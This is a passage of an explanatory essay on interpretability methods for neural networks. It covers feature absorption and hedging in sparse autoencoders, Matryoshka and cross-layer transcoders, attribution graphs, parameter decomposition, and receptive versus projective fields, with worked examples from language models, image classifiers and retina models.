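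The loss rewards accurate reconstructions with little activity, but it doesn't directly reward latents for matching human concepts or the features a network uses.

### Why a general feature goes silent

Suppose a language model's layer has a direction s for "starts with S" and a direction w for the word "short". Both have length 1, and they are at right angles. If we ignore everything else about the words, the activity is s for other words that start with S and s + w for "short". We might expect one latent for s and another for w. But an autoencoder can rebuild the same activity more cheaply:

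| | Separate latents | Merged latent |
|---|---|---|
| Decoder vectors | s and w | s and (s + w)/√2 |
| Latent activity on other S words | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 |
| Latent activity on "short" | 1 and 1 | 0 and √2 |
| Total activity on "short" | 2 | about 1.41 |

Both solutions rebuild s and s + w exactly, so only the activity penalty distinguishes them, and it is lower with the merged latent. The encoder can easily keep the general latent inactive on "short". With the encoder vector s − w, the general latent's input is 1 for other S words and 0 for "short".

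Training can also reach this solution gradually. Let δ be the share of s that the "short" latent has taken over. The general latent then fires at 1 − δ on "short", and the "short" latent has the decoder vector (w + δ·s)/√(1 + δ²) and fires at √(1 + δ²). The total is

C(δ) = 1 − δ + √(1 + δ²)

This total falls steadily from 2 at δ = 0 to about 1.62 at δ = 0.5 and 1.41 at δ = 1, so every small step towards the merged latent lowers the loss. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024), which named this effect feature absorption, gives a similar proof. That proof doesn't hold the merged decoder vector to length 1, so the total falls from 2 to 1. In both versions the autoencoder reduces activity only when the word "short" occurs, but any frequency above zero is enough to lower the loss.

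The merged latent implicitly encodes "starts with S", much as B's firing implied "animal" as well as "dog". But A fired whenever B did, while the general latent here is silent exactly when the "short" latent fires in its place. Someone who looked only at the general latent would conclude that "short" doesn't start with S. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima et al., 2025) similarly describes the direction for "punctuation mark" as "implicitly represented" in the decoder vector of a latent for commas.

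Hinton and colleagues described a code that avoids this problem. The pattern for a chimpanzee has one part that is the same for all apes and another that distinguishes chimpanzees from other apes, so whatever the system connects to the shared part applies to every ape.

### The first-letter experiments

Chanin and colleagues first tested absorption on artificial data whose true features they knew. The data had four perpendicular features in a 50-dimensional space. Feature 0 was active on 25 per cent of inputs and the others on 5 per cent each. When the features were independent, an autoencoder with four latents recovered all of them. When feature 1 could occur only together with feature 0, the latent for feature 0 was inactive whenever feature 1 was active, and the decoder vector for feature 1 combined the directions of both features. The other two features were unaffected.

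Absorption can also be partial. In one test, the strength of feature 0 varied. When both features were at strength 1, the specific latent fired at 1.27 and the general one at only 0.22. When feature 0 fell to 0.75, the general latent did not fire. In another test, feature 1 appeared without feature 0 in 5 per cent of its occurrences. The general latent fired at 0.67 instead of 1 when both features were active.

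The researchers looked for absorption in a real network, Google's language model Gemma-2-2B, using the sparse autoencoders that Google DeepMind had published for it. They gave the model a few words with their first letters, followed by a new word whose first letter it had to supply. They trained a linear probe for each letter on the activity at the new word, then looked for the latents that best matched each probe.

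In layer 3, latent 6510 of an autoencoder with about 16,000 latents seemed to represent "starts with S". Its F1 score, which combines the share of its firings that are correct with the share of S words it detects, was 0.81. But it did not fire on "short", although the probe classified that word correctly and the model could spell it. Latent 1085, which responds to variants of "short", fired instead. Its decoder vector had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe's direction, about a fifth of the figure for latent 6510. But latent 1085 fired about five times as strongly, so it added a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction.

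To test whether the model used that contribution, the researchers measured its score for the correct letter minus the average score for the other letters. Ablating latent 1085 reduced this difference by more than 6, while ablating any other latent changed it by less than 0.5. When they removed the probe's direction from the latent's contribution and repeated the ablation, the effect disappeared. So on "short", the model got the first letter from the part of latent 1085 that pointed along "starts with S".

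To count such cases, the researchers took words that the probe classified correctly but the letter's main latents missed. They counted a case as absorption if one other latent pointed at least slightly along the probe's direction and had a clearly larger ablation effect than the rest. Absorption was more common in wider autoencoders and in those with fewer active latents. It also occurred in autoencoders for two other language models, Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. The count is probably too low, because it leaves out partial absorption and cases where several latents absorb the letter information together. It also stops at layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, because the model then moves the letter information away from the word, so ablation at the word has little effect.

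Absorption differs from feature splitting, in which several specific latents replace a general one. For example, one autoencoder had separate latents for uppercase and lowercase L. A researcher who finds both can still identify every word beginning with L, so this splitting does little harm. In absorption, the general latent remains but misses some cases that are hard to predict. If a latent seemed to detect deception, someone might rely on it without knowing which cases it missed.

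### Hedging and Matryoshka autoencoders

Absorption gets worse with width, but narrowing the autoencoder causes a different problem. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) show in *Feature Hedging* that an autoencoder with too few latents mixes correlated features together.

In one of their examples, a general feature occurs alone on 30 per cent of inputs and together with a specific feature on 10 per cent. The autoencoder has only one latent, whose encoder and decoder share a vector of length 1. If that vector lies at an angle θ from the general feature's direction, tilted towards the specific one, the average reconstruction error is

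0.3·sin²θ + 0.1·(1 − sin 2θ)

A latent that represents the general feature exactly has θ = 0 and an error of 0.1. The error is lowest, at about 0.07, when θ is about 17 degrees. The best single latent therefore adds a little of the specific feature to the reconstruction whenever it fires, even if that feature is absent.

| | Absorption | Hedging |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Penalty on activity | Penalty on reconstruction errors |
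| Condition | One feature never, or rarely, occurs without another | The features are correlated, and one has no latent |
| Gets worse in | Wider autoencoders | Narrower autoencoders |
| Effect on the general latent | Silent on some cases | Mixed with other features |

To measure hedging in language models, the researchers added 64 latents to a trained autoencoder and continued training. If the old latents had been hedging, their decoder vectors should lose their components along the directions that the new latents now represent. The old decoder vectors did shift along the new ones more than chance would predict. The shift was much larger at widths of 4,096 latents and below, but still above zero at 65,536, the largest width they tested.

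Bussmann and colleagues tried to prevent absorption by changing the loss. Their Matryoshka autoencoder, named after the Russian nesting dolls, has to rebuild the activity several times, using only the first m latents each time:

L = Σ over m of |x − x̂_m|²

For Gemma-2-2B, m takes the values 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536. If a general latent is among the first 2,048 and a "short" latent is not, the first reconstruction would be worse whenever the general latent failed to fire on "short". Training therefore pushes the general latent to keep firing on that word.

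With 40 latents active on average, a Matryoshka autoencoder had an absorption rate of 0.05, compared with 0.49 for a standard autoencoder. A typical letter needed one latent instead of three. The reconstruction explained 70 per cent of the variance in activity instead of 72 per cent, and training took about 50 per cent longer. In a small model trained on children's stories, an ordinary autoencoder had a general latent for female words that was active on "Lily", but in a wider ordinary autoencoder that latent was inactive on the name. A Matryoshka autoencoder kept the general latent active on "Lily" and also learned a latent for the name.

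This is a large improvement, but the first 2,048 latents amount to a narrow autoencoder, so they are prone to hedging. In their study of hedging, Chanin and colleagues conclude that Matryoshka training replaces some absorption with hedging. Changing the weights of the different reconstructions gives a better balance but removes neither problem. Different training runs can also produce different latents, a weakness that Martin-Linares and Ling (2026) address in *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*. Over seven rounds of training, they kept only the latents that contributed most to the language model's predictions, and ended with a reusable core of 197.

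### When a shared direction is the cheaper code

Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, calculate when an autoencoder should represent a whole family of features by one shared direction. Suppose "apple", "banana" and "pear" each consist of a shared "fruit" direction v and a direction r_i of their own:

u_i = v + α·r_i

where v and all the r_i have length 1 and are at right angles, and α sets the size of the part that is specific to each fruit. If k fruits are active together, the activity is k·v + α·Σ r_i. Let λ now be the price of each active latent, however strongly it fires.

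- With one latent per fruit, the reconstruction is exact and the cost is λk.
- With only the "fruit" latent, the autoencoder loses every specific part, and the cost is λ + α²k.

The single latent is therefore cheaper when

λ > α²·k / (k − 1)

For α² = 0.5, the threshold is 1 with two active fruits and 0.625 with five. With one active fruit there is no threshold, because both codes use one latent and only the "fruit" code produces an error.

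Zhang and colleagues also call this absorption, but here the general feature absorbs the specific ones, the reverse of what happened to "starts with S". They acknowledge that their notion differs from the first-letter study's. Their formula also doesn't explain that study's results, since only one word is present at a time and k is 1.

In simulations, the transition came within 15 per cent of the formula's prediction in all 30 settings, but the researchers found the transition by computing the two costs directly, so the agreement mainly confirms the algebra. Trained autoencoders are a better test, and they came close to the prediction in 12 of 16 settings. For the language model Pythia-160m, the researchers compared decoder vectors with the general and specific directions of families of nouns. On held-out families, the results followed the predicted order, with correlations of magnitude 0.61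 at layer 6 and 0.91 at layer 11. Random groups of nouns did not reproduce this. Adding a family's general direction to the model's activity raised the model's score for the general category, but adding a specific direction had the same median effect, so this doesn't show that the model uses the general direction as a separate unit.

### Whether absorption belongs to the network or the tool

The autoencoder alone can produce absorption, since absorption occurred even when the researchers built the artificial data from separate features. Dorrell explains why we should expect this in general. In an ideal sparse autoencoder, each of any two latents must sometimes be active while the other is off. "Labrador" can never be active while "dog" is off, so the pair is unstable unless their directions coincide. The autoencoder can lower its loss by splitting "dog" into breeds, or by turning it into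 "dog, but not a labrador".

Dorrell checked about 3,700 latents of an autoencoder for GPT-2 small and found no pair that broke this condition on the kind of text used in training. Some pairs did break it on French and German Wikipedia and on computer code. On French text, for example, a latent for French loan words was active whenever a certain grammatical latent was. So whether one latent's firing implies another's depends partly on the text. Dorrell's analysis assumes an autoencoder that has minimised its loss perfectly, which real ones only approximate. But it gives a good reason not to conclude that a network has no general features just because its autoencoder has no general latents.

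We can tell whether the network itself has a separate "starts with S" feature on "short" only by looking at how later stages use the activity. The activity s + w is a single vector, and the network could treat it as one feature or two. If later stages read s from "short" in the same way as from other S words, then s is a separate feature for them. The ablation of latent 1085 is evidence that they do, because its effect on spelling depended on the component along s, a direction that the probe had learned from many words. In this case, at least, absorption seems to come from the tool rather than the network.

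A network could still absorb features without an autoencoder. The calculation that favours the merged latent applies to any system that benefits from keeping total activity low, such as a brain, which uses energy for every spike. A neuron for a general category might therefore stay silent when a more specific neuron fires. This is only a possibility inferred from the calculation, but it means we can't assume that the autoencoder always causes absorption.

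If latent 6510 is silent on a word, then, the word may still start with S, the layer may still contain that information, and later stages may still use it. A better test adds up what all the active latents contribute along the probe's direction p:

share = Σ z_i·(d_i·p) / (x·p)

where d_i is the decoder vector of latent i. Chanin and colleagues suggest a measure of this kind for absorbing latents. In the example with s and w, p is s, and the merged latent contributes √2 × 1/√2 = 1. This is the whole of x·s, so the "starts with S" direction is fully present on "short" although the general latent is off. However, the test requires a probe, and so a set of labelled examples. The main advantage of sparse autoencoders, as Martin-Linares and Ling point out, is that they can find features without labels.

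## Features computed at a layer and features carried into it

The latent for "short" came from an autoencoder trained on layer 3 of Gemma-2-2B, but this does not show that layer 3 computed the word or its first letter. Each layer of a transformer passes on most of what it receives, so its activity mixes features it computed with features from earlier layers.

### A running sum

A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each token, and each layer adds to the list instead of replacing it. If x_l is the list after layer l, then

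x_l = x_(l−1) + a_l + m_l

Here a_l comes from attention, which brings in information from other tokens, and m_l comes from the MLP (multi-layer perceptron), a small feedforward network that works on one token at a time. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream, and *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gives the standard account of it. A layer "writes" a feature by adding a direction to the stream, and a later layer "reads" the feature by taking a weighted sum of the stream's entries. *Talking Heads* describes two language models in which layers write features into small subspaces of the stream and later layers read them from those subspaces.

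Suppose a probe reads the direction p. Its score after layer 20 is a sum of contributions from the token's starting values and from every layer so far:

p·x_20 = p·x_0 + Σ p·(a_l + m_l), for l = 1 to 20

Now suppose that only layers 3 and 12 write anything along p:

| Layer | Written along p at this layer | Probe's score after this layer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 5 | 5 |
| 4 to 11 | 0 | 5 |
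| 12 | 1 | 6 |
| 13 to 20 | 0 | 6 |

If we train a separate probe on each layer, 18 probes will find the feature, and 18 sparse autoencoders could each learn a latent for it. Someone who reads these results layer by layer will count 18 representations, although one layer computed the feature and another strengthened it.

Inheritance is more literal in the residual stream than in the dog example, where B's firing implied "animal" but B did not pass on A's signal as a separate quantity. The vector that layer 3 wrote to the stream is still there at layer 20 unless a later layer has cancelled it. Conditional probing with the layer below as its baseline would not credit layers 4 to 11 with the feature, but it needs labelled examples.

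### Transcoders

An autoencoder trained on x_20 has to rebuild the whole stream, including everything that earlier layers wrote. A transcoder has a smaller target. It learns sparse features that reproduce the output of one MLP from that MLP's input. If we leave out constant terms, it computes

z_l = σ(E_l·h_l)

m̂_l = D_l·z_l

where h_l is the MLP's input, m̂_l is the attempted reproduction of its output m_l, and σ sets weak activity to zero. The rows of E_l are the directions that the features read, and the columns of D_l are the directions that they write. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda introduced transcoders in 2024 to trace computations through MLPs, which is hard to do with autoencoders because each latent typically combines a very large number of neurons.

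In the example, the transcoder for layer 8 needs no feature that writes p, because the MLP there adds nothing along p. The transcoder may still have features that read p and write something else. But the transcoder for layer 12 does need a feature that writes p, so the same content appears twice. *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit et al., 2026) reports that similar features often emerge at several layers and fill descriptions of a network with duplicates.

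The cross-layer transcoder removes many of these duplicates. Each of its features reads the stream at one layer but can write to the MLP output of that layer and of every later layer:

m̂_l = Σ D_(k→l)·z_k, for all k ≤ l

A single feature that reads at layer 3 can now write 5 along p at layer 3 and 1 at layer 12. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, trained cross-layer transcoders on an 18-layer language model and on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, with up to 30 million features. They minimised

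L = Σ |m̂_l − m_l|² + λ·Σ tanh(c·|D_i|·z_i)

where the first sum runs over layers and the second over features. D_i is a long vector made by joining all the directions that feature i writes, at every layer, and λ and c are constants. The second term keeps most features silent on any given input.

### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph shows which features influenced which others on a single prompt. To build one, Ameisen and colleagues run the prompt through the model, replace the MLPs with transcoder features, and hold the attention patterns and scaling factors at the values they had on that prompt. All the paths from one feature to the next are then linear. The edge from a source feature s to a target feature t has the weight

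A_(s→t) = a_s·w_(s→t)

where a_s is the activity of the source and w_(s→t) measures how strongly the directions it writes overlap with the direction that the target reads, including what attention copies from one token to another. Apart from a constant, the target's total input is the sum of its incoming edges. The graph also has nodes for the prompt's tokens, for the possible outputs and for errors in the transcoder's reconstruction.

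Suppose a feature at layer 15 reads p. With per-layer transcoders, it has an incoming edge of weight 5 from layer 3 and another of weight 1 from layer 12. With a cross-layer transcoder, it has a single edge of weight 6 from layer 3. Carried content therefore appears as a long edge with no nodes in between, and a newly computed feature appears as a node with its own inputs.

Ameisen and colleagues' graph of how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 contains both carried and newly computed features. Features for "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" start at the two numbers, and attention carries them to the equals sign, where a new feature responds to the combination of a 6 and a 9. This new feature feeds a feature for "the sum ends in 5". A parallel path estimates the sum at about 92, and the two paths together give 95.

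The feature for 6 and 9 has to come before any general feature for sums that end in 5. A feature that fired for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 would also have to fire for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, for the same reason that a linear readout can't compute XOR. The researchers first labelled some features like the one for 6 and 9 "the sum ends in 5" because that was what followed in the text, so the label described what later stages did with the feature rather than the inputs that activated it.

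To test the graph, the researchers changed features in Haiku itself. When they set the "ends in 6" features to the negative of their usual values, the later features for the final digit weakened, the estimate of the size hardly changed, and the model answered 98, which ends in the digit that 9 + 9 would give. But the same intervention on "ends in 9" gave 91, not the 92 that 6 + 6 would suggest. The graph correctly showed which features feed which others, but it did not predict the exact answer.

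### Where the replacement departs from the network

The graph describes a replacement for the network, and the replacement can produce the right output through a different computation. Without corrections, Ameisen and colleagues' largest cross-layer transcoder for the 18-layer model produced the same next token as the original on 50 per cent of test prompts. To build an attribution graph for a prompt, they add error nodes containing the part of each MLP's output that the transcoder misses, so the replacement matches the original exactly on that prompt. But the match may not hold after a change to the models' activity. One layer after such a change, its effects in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, and the differences grew quickly over further layers.

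The cross-layer design can also hide real steps. Suppose a network runs the earlier two-step test of whether x, y and z are all true. Its first MLP writes h = max(0, x + y − 1), and its second writes o = max(0, h + z − 1). An accurate transcoder would have one feature for each step. A cross-layer transcoder can instead use two features that both read at the first layer:

F = max(0, x + y + z − 2), which writes h at the first layer and o at the second

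G = max(0, x + y − z − 1), which writes only h

F fires when all three inputs are true, and G fires when only x and y are. This reproduces both MLPs exactly on all eight inputs, but no feature reads h.

The loss is also lower for this version. When x, y and z are all true, the accurate version has two active features, each of which writes a vector of length 1, so the sum of length times activity is 2. In this version only F is active, and it writes both directions as a single vector of length √2, so the total is about 1.41. The tanh in the penalty does not change which total is larger. When only x and y are true, the two versions have the same penalty. The merged latent for "short" had a lower penalty for the same reason, but here merging removes a step of the computation.

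We can distinguish the two versions by intervening on h. If we set h to 0 after the first layer while x, y and z are true, the original network's output falls to 0, but the transcoder's output stays at 1 because F has already fired.

Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge this risk. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the per-layer transcoders produced a path of seven Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer transcoder reduced to features at layer 1. The shorter graph is easier to read, but it omits steps in which Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature and the two groups then strengthen each other. If the original model also takes these steps, the cross-layer graph misrepresents how the model reaches the answer. The average path from input to output was 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with per-layer ones. We can't tell from these figures how much of the difference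 comes from duplicate features in the per-layer graphs and how much from computation missing from the cross-layer graphs.

Attribution graphs that freeze attention can trace carried content to its source, but they don't explain why the network moved it. For example, given a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt", a language model predicts "Sally". The graph shows that the earlier "Sally" led to the output, but not that the model attended to that word because "Aunt" came before it.

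The same method can estimate how much of a layer's output depends on features read at earlier layers. Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues (2026), in *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?*, trained cross-layer transcoders on CLIP, a model that matches images with text. If c_(k→l) is what the features of layer k write to the MLP output of layer l, then layer k's share is

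(c_(k→l)·m̂_l) / |m̂_l|²

and the shares add up to 1. For tokens that represent patches of the image, most of each layer's output depended on features read at that same layer. For the token that gathers information about the whole image, the credit was spread over many earlier layers. Contributions from only four of the 12 layers were enough to recover the model's original accuracy at classifying images. This shows that a few layers' features suffice for the final output, but a large share for an early layer could still come from a shortcut like F.

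### Tracing a probe to its sources

Most attribution graphs explain why a model chose its next token, so they omit content that the model represents but does not express there. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, use a probe's score as the target instead. Their method, Concept-Targeted Attribution, starts from

S = p·x_l

where p is the difference between the average activity on positive and negative examples, scaled to length 1, and works back to the features that produced the score. They trained probes for toxicity, sentiment, reasoning and truthfulness on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B.

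For each graph, they chose the layer where the average score of positive examples rose most steeply, and took this as the place where the model builds the concept. They did not simply choose the layer with the most accurate probe, because a layer can score well just by retaining what earlier layers wrote. Their choice is reasonable, but the score also rises if the whole stream grows in length without changing direction, so a steep rise doesn't have to mean that the layer computed anything new about the concept.

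For 50 prompts per concept, they built one graph for the probe and one for the next token. They then removed the features that appeared only in the probe's graph, only in the output's graph, or in both. These are the results for Gemma-2-2B:

| Features removed | Toxicity score | Output token changed | Truthfulness score | Output token changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 102.5 | 0% | 41.9 | 0% |
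| Only in the probe's graph | 41.3 | 0% | 29.8 | 25% |
| Only in the output's graph | 101.8 | 100% | 41.8 | 100% |
| In both graphs | 36.5 | 38% | 2.9 | 67% |

For toxicity, the features behind the probe's score were partly separate from those behind the next token. The last row contradicts Palit and colleagues' conclusion that the two rely on "causally non-overlapping circuits". About 166 features appeared in both graphs, and removing them lowered the toxicity score more than removing the roughly 190 that appeared only in the probe's graph. The shared features mattered even more for truthfulness, where they accounted for most of the score. Because the method sorts features by their calculated influence, those found only in the output's graph should have little effect on the probe. The near-zero changes in the third row mainly confirm that the calculation was accurate.

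The Llama results are weaker. Removing the features found only in the toxicity probe's graph lowered the score from 0.43 to −0.10 without changing any output token, but removing the shared features raised it to 0.67. For sentiment, the prompts were all negative and the score started at −0.47. Palit and colleagues expected removing the probe-only features to bring it towards zero, but it rose to 2.40. The truthfulness probe was right only 55.2 per cent of the time, and removing the 11 or so features found only in its graph left its score at 0.11. Because the probe was so close to chance, this result is almost no evidence of how Llama represents truth.

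The graphs are more useful for tracing where a probe's information comes from. The toxicity score in Gemma rose most steeply at layer 22, but two features from the first transcoder layer explained much of the difference between prompts. One fires on insults about a person's mental capacity, and the other on expletives and slurs. When either was present, the predicted score shifted by more than 17 points. The training data paired toxic sentences with polite versions of the same content to isolate the intent to harm, but the pairs differ in exactly these words. Much of what the probe detects at layer 22 therefore seems to be vocabulary that the model had already recognised in the first layer.

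The second of these features also appeared in 87 of 100 graphs for the sentiment probe. There it fired about equally on positive and negative film reviews, and Palit and colleagues describe it as a marker of film-review style. The feature's two quite different labels reflect the datasets the researchers examined it on.

They also measured how much the graphs for the same prompt changed from one layer's probe to the next. Starting somewhere between layers 8 and 12, neighbouring graphs shared about 90 per cent of their combined features. Probes at successive later layers therefore mostly read the output of the same upstream features.

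### Features that match single neurons

Transcoders became popular because single neurons seemed too polysemantic to interpret. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, found that many transcoder features are close copies of single neurons. They compared the directions each feature reads from and writes to with those of every neuron in the MLP, and counted a match if both directions had a cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7 with those of the same neuron. They treated a neuron's positive and negative activity as two units.

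In 13 transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models, these "neuron features" were a minority of the features but typically accounted for about half of the activity in late layers. In the late layers of the Gemma 3 models, their share of all features rose from 6 per cent in the smallest model to 37 per cent in the largest, and their share of activity from 58 to 83 per cent. They were much rarer in early layers.

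Neuron features also match the MLP's own computation more closely than the other features do. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared how the transcoder's and the MLP's outputs respond to small changes in the input. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the whole transcoder scored about 0.3, the neuron features alone scored about the same, and all other features together scored about 0.05. When they trained two transcoders that differed only in their random starting weights, most of the features that appeared in both were neuron features. At a width of about 32,000 features, for example, 7,600 of the 9,800 shared features were neuron features.

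This makes neurons better candidates for intermediate units than they seemed in the last section, but transcoders are not redundant. For 76 per cent of a set of two-word phrases, the best transcoder feature responded most strongly to the phrase itself, while the best neuron almost never did. When Gemma 3 4B translated the Russian word for "red", three polysemantic neurons were active, and the transcoder had features for "red" that mixed two to four neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure whether the model itself represents such features.

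Their results also show that, in cross-layer transcoders for Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, features that wrote more to later layers tended to be less similar to neurons, with correlations between −0.59 and −0.93. This preliminary finding suggests that the long edges, which mark content as carried, may be the least reliable part of a cross-layer graph, including the graphs in the previous experiment.

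### Decomposing the weights

Another approach decomposes the network's parameters instead of its activations. The residual stream carries features past a layer without using the layer's weights, so these features appear in the layer's parameters only if the layer uses them.

*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) splits each weight matrix into rank-one matrices:

W = Σ u_i·v_iᵀ

Each component reads one direction, v_i, and writes another, u_i, in proportion to what it reads. The components must add up to the original weights, and as few as possible should matter on any one input. The method also estimates each component's causal importance on each input, meaning whether the output depends on that component. An earlier method, Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition, took a great deal of memory because each component was as large as the whole network. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*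 (2026) extends the approach with adversarial parameter decomposition, which looks for small sets of components that are both necessary and sufficient for the network's output.

Suppose a layer has the weights

W = u_1·v_1ᵀ + u_2·v_2ᵀ

where v_1 and v_2 have length 1 and are at right angles, as are u_1 and u_2. The stream contains v_1 and also a carried feature q, at right angles to both v_1 and v_2. The layer's output is W·(v_1 + q) = u_1. A probe can still find q in the stream after this layer, but no component of W reads or writes it. We could delete the second component without changing the output on this input, so only the first is causally important here.

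*Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) distinguishes parameter decomposition from methods that study activity. Those methods identify what fired on an input and what effect it had, but they do not divide the model itself into a small set of reusable mechanisms. Parameter decomposition is therefore better for determining a layer's local function, but not for determining what a unit's activity implies about the world.

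The weights alone also don't settle how to divide them. The matrix above is equally

W = ½·(u_1 + u_2)·(v_1 + v_2)ᵀ + ½·(u_1 − u_2)·(v_1 − v_2)ᵀ

If v_1 and v_2 usually occur separately, the first division is simpler, because it needs one component per input and the second needs two. If they always occur together at equal strength, the second division is simpler, because it needs only one component and the first needs two. So for the same weights, the mechanisms the method finds in a layer depend partly on the network's inputs.

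## What a unit does to later stages

Transcoders and parameter decomposition identify what a layer reads and writes, but its output matters only if later stages respond to it. A small network from the 1980s shows that a unit's inputs can mislead us about its role if we don't also look at its outputs.

### Shape from shading

In 1962, Hubel and Wiesel reported that single neurons in a cat's visual cortex respond better to bars and edges at a particular angle than to spots of light. Researchers generally assumed that these neurons detect the boundaries of objects. In *Network model of shape-from-shading*, Lehky and Sejnowski (1988) trained an artificial network on a task without boundaries, working out how a surface curves from gradual changes in shading across it. Sejnowski and Lehky (1987) describe the network in detail in *Neural Network Models of Visual Processing*.

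At any point on a smooth surface, the directions of greatest and least curvature lie at right angles to each other. The curvatures in these two directions are the principal curvatures. On a cylinder, for example, one runs around the side and the other, which is zero, runs along the length. The network had to report both principal curvatures and their directions, whatever the direction of the light. It had three layers:

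- The input layer had 61 "on" units, which respond to a bright spot with a darker surround, and 61 "off" units, which respond to the reverse. Cells in the retina and the lateral geniculate nucleus respond in the same way.
- The hidden layer had 27 units, whose connections came entirely from training.
- The output layer had 24 units in four rows of six. The six units in a row preferred different directions of curvature. Two rows stood for the larger principal curvature and two for the smaller, with one row of each pair for convex surfaces and the other for concave ones.

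The training set contained 2,000 images of matte surfaces, each a simple bump or hollow. The light always came from above, because a bump lit from above can look the same as a hollow lit from below. After each image, the learning algorithm adjusted the weights slightly to bring the outputs closer to the correct values. After about 40,000 presentations, the outputs had an average correlation of 0.9 with the correct values, and the network also did well on new images.

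Most of the hidden units developed bands of excitation and inhibition at a particular angle, much like the "simple cells" of V1. Someone who tested them with bars of light would have called them bar or edge detectors, even though the training images contained no sharp boundaries and no output unit signalled an edge.

The connections from the hidden units to the output layer showed what each unit contributed. Some units mainly affected the outputs for particular directions of curvature. Others distinguished convex from concave surfaces and had little effect on direction. One of these strongly inhibited the outputs for convex surfaces of any orientation. A few units with circular receptive fields seemed to help compare the two principal curvatures. Sejnowski and Lehky named a unit's pattern of outgoing connections its projective field, by analogy with the receptive field.

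### What the network refutes

The network is a counterexample to the common inference that a unit that responds best to edges must have the function of detecting them. This counterexample is enough to establish Lehky and Sejnowski's conclusion that we can't reliably deduce a neuron's function from its receptive field alone, and that we also need to know its effects on the next stage.

Sejnowski and Lehky suggest that neurons in V1 may compute curvature, but they offer this only as an alternative interpretation and do not show that it is true. They also point out that people can judge curvature only roughly from local shading. The same neuron could also help detect edges in one circuit and estimate curvature in another.

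The case doesn't show that a unit's responses are irrelevant to its role. Mapping a receptive field with bars tests only a small part of the composed function. If we recorded a hidden unit's responses to thousands of shaded surfaces, we would find that they depend on curvature, but also on brightness gradients and orientation. We can't determine from the responses alone which of these properties later stages use. A hidden unit can acquire a new role when only its outgoing connections change, much as the typist's motor neuron came to indicate something new when its upstream stages changed.

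The projective field was easy to interpret because the researchers had decided in advance what each of the 24 outputs would stand for. Nobody has done this for the visual cortex, so if we know only that a V1 neuron excites certain V2 neurons, we still have to find out what the V2 neurons do.

### Activity times sensitivity

In a network with one hidden layer, the outgoing weights give a good picture of a unit's projective field. In a deeper network, a unit's effect on the output also depends on which other units are active. Contribution measures therefore calculate the effect separately for each input. The simplest multiplies a unit's activity by the output's sensitivity to it:

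c_j = h_j · ∂y/∂h_j

Here h_j is the activity of unit j, y is the output, and the derivative ∂y/∂h_j is the rate at which y changes when h_j changes slightly.

For example, suppose that three units determine an output by the rule

y = 3·h1 − 0.5·h2 + 2·max(0, h3 − 12)

and that on some input their activities are 1, 4 and 10.

| Unit | Activity | Sensitivity of the output | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
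| h1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| h2 | 4 | −0.5 | −2 |
| h3 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

The output is 1. The most active unit, h3, contributes nothing because it is below the threshold of 12, and h2 lowers the output. Someone looking only at activity would have picked out h3 and h2 and overlooked h1, the only unit that raises the output.

The formula can also greatly overstate a contribution. If h3 rises to 13, the output becomes 3 and its sensitivity to h3 becomes 2, so the formula gives h3 a contribution of 26. But silencing h3 would lower the output by only 2. Integrated Gradients corrects this by averaging the sensitivity as all the activities rise together from zero to their actual values. The sensitivity to h3 is 2 only over the last thirteenth of the way, and zero before that, so its average is 2/13 and the contribution is 13 × 2/13 = 2. The three contributions are now 3, −2 and 2, which add up to the output.

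### Contributions in an image classifier and the retina

In *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026) applied such measures to the image classifier ResNet-50. In their method, CODEC, they used Integrated Gradients to calculate how much every channel in selected layers contributed to the score of the network's top category for each of 50,000 photographs. They then trained sparse autoencoders on these contributions rather than on the channels' activity. Each autoencoder latent, called a mode, is a group of channels that tend to contribute together.

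In every layer examined, contributions were sparser than activity, meaning that fewer channels accounted for most of the total. Contributions also became sparser with depth. In early layers, channels that strongly supported the top category at some positions in the image also tended to oppose it strongly at others. This tendency weakened in later layers. Activity can't show such opposition because it is never negative in ResNet-50.

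To test the modes, Melander and colleagues took the two most closely associated with the category "black widow" and removed the top 2 per cent of channels. The network then recognised far fewer black widows but did about as well as before on other categories. When they instead kept only selected channels, the network could recognise black widows and little else. Across the 1,000 categories, contributions identified the necessary channels more reliably than activity did.

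This comparison somewhat favours contributions, since both they and the test measure effects on the output. But the test was still needed, because contributions come from the network's sensitivity to small changes, while removing a channel is a large one. In a further experiment on the deeper half of a vision transformer, removing the features whose activity best matched a category harmed other categories more than the category itself. Some of the activity most closely associated with a category therefore seems to count against it.

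They also studied small network models of the retina, which predict how ganglion cells respond to natural scenes. The models' hidden units correlate closely with recordings from real retinal interneurons that were not used to fit the models. A single active mode often gave different ganglion cells similar receptive fields. When several modes drove a cell together, its receptive field changed from moment to moment, from the familiar centre and surround to oriented or textured patterns. If real retinas work this way, a ganglion cell does not have one fixed receptive field, but so far this has been found only in the models.

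### The receiver's view

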